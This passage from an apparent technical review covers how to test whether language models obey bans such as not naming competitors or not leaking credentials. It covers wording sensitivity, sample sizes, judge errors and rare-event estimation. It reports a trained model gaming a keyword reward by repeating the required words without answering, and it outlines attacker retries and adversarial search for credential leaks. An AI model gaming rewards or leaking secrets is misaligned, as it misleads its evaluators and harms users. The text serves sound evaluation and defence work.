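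Yamashita and colleagues ran each objective three times, which is enough to detect only large differences. The standard deviation between their runs reached 2.7 percentage points for the two simple rewards. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point difference would require about 100 runs of each objective, while the same chance of detecting a five-point difference would require only four or five.

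The results should report the violation rate, the all-pass rate (the share of replies that meet every constraint) and reply quality separately, since training can improve the first two while making replies worse. They should also show how often the model uses a word banned in other prompts when no rule forbids it.

### Constraints the model has not seen

A model may learn the particular rules in its training data without getting better at following rules in general. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) ran the main test of this in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. They wrote 29 new types of constraint for training and 58 others for a held-out benchmark, IFBench. They used GRPO to train models on the 29 new types and the 25 in IFEval. Their reward adds up the scores for the individual constraints, so it is closer to the pass-rate reward than to the conjunctive one.

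Tülu 3 8B, an open model already trained with DPO, improved from 81.1 to 92.2 per cent on IFEval, whose constraint types were in the training data. On IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints, it improved from 25.5 to 44.6 per cent, so the training carried over, but the model still failed more than half the time. Training on up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training on fewer, even though IFBench prompts have at most two. Peng and colleagues also found that training on five types of constraint improved compliance with most of the other types in IFEval.

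These gains are weak evidence of how well a model will obey unfamiliar prohibitions. The training rules include bans on keywords, full stops and exclamation marks, but the only plain ban among the 58 held-out types of rule is one against whitespace. Most of the others require something difficult, such as ten palindromes or sentences of steadily increasing length. The pink elephant experiment tested bans on unfamiliar subjects, but only one ban at a time. An adequate test would hold out both some competitors' names and some whole kinds of ban, such as every rule about punctuation.

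Testing on familiar constraints can also exaggerate the difference between training methods. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained the Tülu model on the same prompts with DPO and with GRPO, GRPO scored higher by 10 points on IFEval (89.7 to 79.7 per cent) but by only 1.3 points on IFBench (30.6 to 29.3). IFBench has 300 prompts, so 1.3 points is about four prompts.

The training also produced clear signs of over-optimisation. On AlpacaEval 2, a general test of response quality, the Tülu model's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In response to a prompt about the most profitable price for a flower shop's plants, which also required certain keywords, the trained model repeated the keywords in bold without addressing the problem.

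Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix this with a reward model that scores general quality. Any response with a positive constraint reward gained 1 point if its quality score was above a threshold and lost 0.5 if it wasn't. This brought the AlpacaEval score back to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30, so about three-quarters of the gain on unfamiliar constraints was lost. That run lasted 1,100 steps, while a typical run lasted about 2,000, which may explain some of the loss.

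### The same rule in other words

Users and developers word the same rule in many ways. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the wording matters by asking models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The task, the target and the checking program stayed the same while the wording changed. The table gives the average for eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

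| Wording of the rule | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9 |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1 |

The last two rows are also worded negatively, so the table doesn't show that models handle negative wording badly in general. In a follow-up with nine models, Zhan and colleagues moved the number to the end of a positive sentence. Compliance fell from 54.9 to 36.7 per cent, close to the 33.8 per cent for the worst "avoid" wording in the table. Sentence structure evidently accounts for much of the effect. The experiment tested a requirement that models often fail to meet even when it is worded plainly, so the effect on a ban could be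 smaller or larger.

Wording also changed which model scored best. Under the rule "Use no word count except N", 24.1 per cent of model pairs swapped places compared with the plain wording, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Claude Opus 4.8 at the top. A ranking of training objectives might depend just as much on wording, especially when their scores differ by only a few points. An evaluation should therefore test each ban in several wordings, including some that never appear in training, and report the score on the worst wording as well as the average.

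Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, used a broader set of variations. For each of the 541 prompts in IFEval, they wrote nine related ones: three rewordings, three with an extra rule, and three with a changed detail or task. GPT-5, the best of 46 models, passed 95.9 per cent of the original prompts but passed all ten versions of only 78.4 per cent.

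That fall is partly arithmetic, since a model that passed each of ten unrelated prompts 95.9 per cent of the time would pass all ten only 66 per cent of the time. Rewording alone also lowered the score less than the headline figure suggests. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4 per cent of cases. With the extra rules, the equivalent figure was 86.5 per cent, even though the checker ignored those rules. This is more evidence that adding a constraint can make a model less likely to meet the existing ones.

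Training on related prompts seems to help. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on such prompts, the share of cases where it passed all ten versions rose to over 45 per cent. Training on general instructions slightly reduced that share. But the training and test prompts came from the same originals, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so the model may have learned those particular tasks rather than how to cope with new wordings.

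### How many clean replies are enough?

If a model violates a ban at rate $p$, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ independent replies is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A developer who finds no violations in $n$ replies can be 95 per cent confident that the true violation rate is below about $3/n$. Claiming a rate under 0.1 per cent with that confidence takes about 3,000 replies with no violations, or about 4,700 with one.

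The model's true violation rate also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. At a rate of 0.05 per cent, half the limit, it would produce 3,000 replies without a violation only 22 per cent of the time. At 0.01 per cent, it would do so 74 per cent of the time.

Testing ten prohibitions at six loads gives 60 combinations. Each needs 3,000 clean replies, so each model needs 180,000. Testing four objectives with three runs each, plus the untrained model, means 13 models and about 2.3 million replies. This would give 95 per cent confidence in each combination separately, but not in all 60 together. If every true rate were exactly 0.1 per cent, about three combinations would still pass by chance. For 95 per cent confidence in all 60 together, each combination needs about 7,100 clean replies.

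Comparing objectives can require less testing than showing that violations are almost absent. An experimenter needs about 4,700 replies from each model to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a violation rate of 1 per cent from one of 0.5 per cent.

These figures assume independent replies to prompts that represent real use. Models tend to fail repeatedly on the same prompts, so 100 replies to each of 30 prompts provide far less information than 3,000 replies to different prompts. If the correlation between replies to the same prompt is 0.1, the 100 replies to each of 30 prompts are equivalent to only about 275 independent ones, and finding no failures among them puts an upper bound of roughly 1.1 per cent on the failure rate.

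### When the judge makes mistakes

Checking a ban on expressing a certain meaning requires a judge model, and even if the judge rarely errs, its false flags can outnumber real violations. Suppose 0.5 per cent of replies violate the ban, and the judge catches 90 per cent of violations but wrongly flags 1 per cent of compliant replies. In 100,000 replies, it flags 450 of the 500 violations and 995 compliant replies, so about 69 per cent of its flags are false. With the same judge, a model that never broke the ban would still get about 30 flags in a 3,000-reply test.

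If the judge's error rates are known, they can correct the estimate. With $f$ as the share of replies flagged, $s$ as the share of violations caught and $a$ as the false-alarm rate, the true rate is

$$v = \frac{f-a}{s-a}$$

The correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate $a$. In the example it gives the right answer, 0.5 per cent, but a developer who believed that $a$ was 1.2 per cent would get 0.28 per cent. To measure $a$ to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 38,000 compliant replies.

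People can check every reply the judge flags, about 43 in a test of 3,000, which is much less work than reading them all. This removes the judge's false alarms but doesn't find the violations it misses. If the judge catches 90 per cent of violations, the developer needs about 3,300 replies with no confirmed violations to claim a violation rate under 0.1 per cent. The judge should be different from the verifier used in training, since the model may have learned to produce the violations that verifier misses.

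### Rates too low to count

Sampling becomes impractical for very rare outputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested alternatives on small models with one, two or four layers. Each method estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice for the next word across a defined set of random prompts. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion prompts to establish the true rates, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

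*Importance sampling* looks for prompts that trigger the rare output and corrects for how unusual they are. If the search makes a certain prompt 1,000 times more common than in normal use, each violation on that prompt counts as one thousandth of a violation. This method gave the best results, but it depends on finding prompts that cause the output.

*Activation extrapolation* can estimate the probability of an output without finding an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton's main version splits the model's internal state on each prompt into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 runs, this yields about 4.3 billion artificial states, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token. This assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

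In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that, for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often turned up no triggering prompt and returned an estimate of zero, while extrapolation tended to give estimates that were too high. Their own method divides a rare event into a series of more common steps, so six steps with a one-in-ten chance each give a probability of one in a million. It was more accurate overall in two of the three models and about equal in the third. But extrapolation could score better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, as it probably should for a safety rule.

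None of this work is ready for use in a customer assistant. The experiments covered small models and single tokens, but an assistant can break a rule anywhere in a reply and in many different wordings. Each estimate also applies only to the chosen distribution of prompts, so a change in what customers ask could make a rare violation common.

For a list of banned words, a developer with access to the model's probabilities can use a simpler method. The model writes replies with the banned words blocked, and a program records the probability $p_t$ that the blocked words would otherwise have had at each step. The violation rate without the block is then

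$$v = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_t (1-p_t)\right]$$

If the forbidden name "Orange" has a probability of 0.00002 at each of fifty points in a reply, the risk of a violation is about 0.1 per cent, even though the name never appears in that reply. Every reply therefore helps to estimate the risk, not just the rare ones that contain a violation. The estimate can still be far too low if most of the risk comes from a few unusual prompts that the sample missed.

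### Later training, long conversations and tools

A test result applies only to the version of the model that the developer tested. Fine-tuning on school mathematics weakened one model's refusals, so a company should expect updates to its assistant to weaken a ban on certain outputs too. To compare objectives, an experimenter could fine-tune each finished model on harmless, unrelated text and repeat the violation test after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps. If outsiders can modify the model, the experiment should also include training aimed at restoring the forbidden output.

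Long conversations need to be tested separately. Gamage proposes a "Safe Turn Depth", the point in a conversation at which compliance with a rule drops to 50 per cent. For the bullet-point ban it was 10.6 turns in Mistral Large 3 and 7.1 in Qwen 3.5. A developer would want a much stricter threshold, because a model close to that depth breaks the rule almost half the time. Gamage ran 30 trials for most combinations of model, conversation length and tool set. Even 30 trials without a violation can't rule out a violation rate of 9 per cent.

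Gamage argues that a ban on bullet points has the same structure as a rule against disclosing internal server names, since both are standing instructions that suppress something a model would naturally write. Gamage acknowledges that nobody has tested whether security rules decay at the same rate as formatting rules. They could decay more slowly, because a model may have had safety training that makes it careful with passwords, and Gamage deliberately chose formatting rules that such training doesn't cover. They could also decay faster, because a password can be exactly what a user needs to finish a task, which creates much more pressure to break the rule than a preference for bullet points does. Gamage's trials also had no attacker trying to extract anything.

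An experimenter could test whether success at avoiding bullet points predicts success at keeping credentials secret by running the same trained models on both kinds of rule. Using fake credentials would make the test safe. An agent would find them in a configuration file during a task in which quoting them would be useful, such as writing a working set-up script. The checker would have to read every message, tool call and saved file, because an agent can leak a password in a web request without showing it to the user. It would also have to detect passwords that the agent had split up or encoded.

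### Style rules and safety rules

For the competitor ban, the evidence described so far could be enough. If the assistant writes a million replies a month, a violation rate of 0.1 per cent means about 1,000 replies that name a competitor. The company may well accept that rate and correct the violations it finds. It needs about 3,000 replies to its own customers' questions with no violations, tests with several wordings of the rule, a check that answers remain useful, and better results than a filter would give.

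A single leaked credential can do serious damage. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a model leaks one in fewer than a million replies would take about 3 million replies without a leak, and the result would apply only to ordinary customers' prompts. An attacker chooses unusual prompts and can keep trying. Even if no prompt had more than a 0.1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts could have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To test a safety rule, people or other models therefore need to search deliberately for the worst prompts and report a separate result for each kind of attack.

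Failing to find a prompt that elicits a forbidden output doesn't prove that none exists, so the developer also needs protection that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. For credentials, the simplest option is to keep them out of the text the model reads. The agent can write a request without the password, and a separate program can insert the password just before sending the request.
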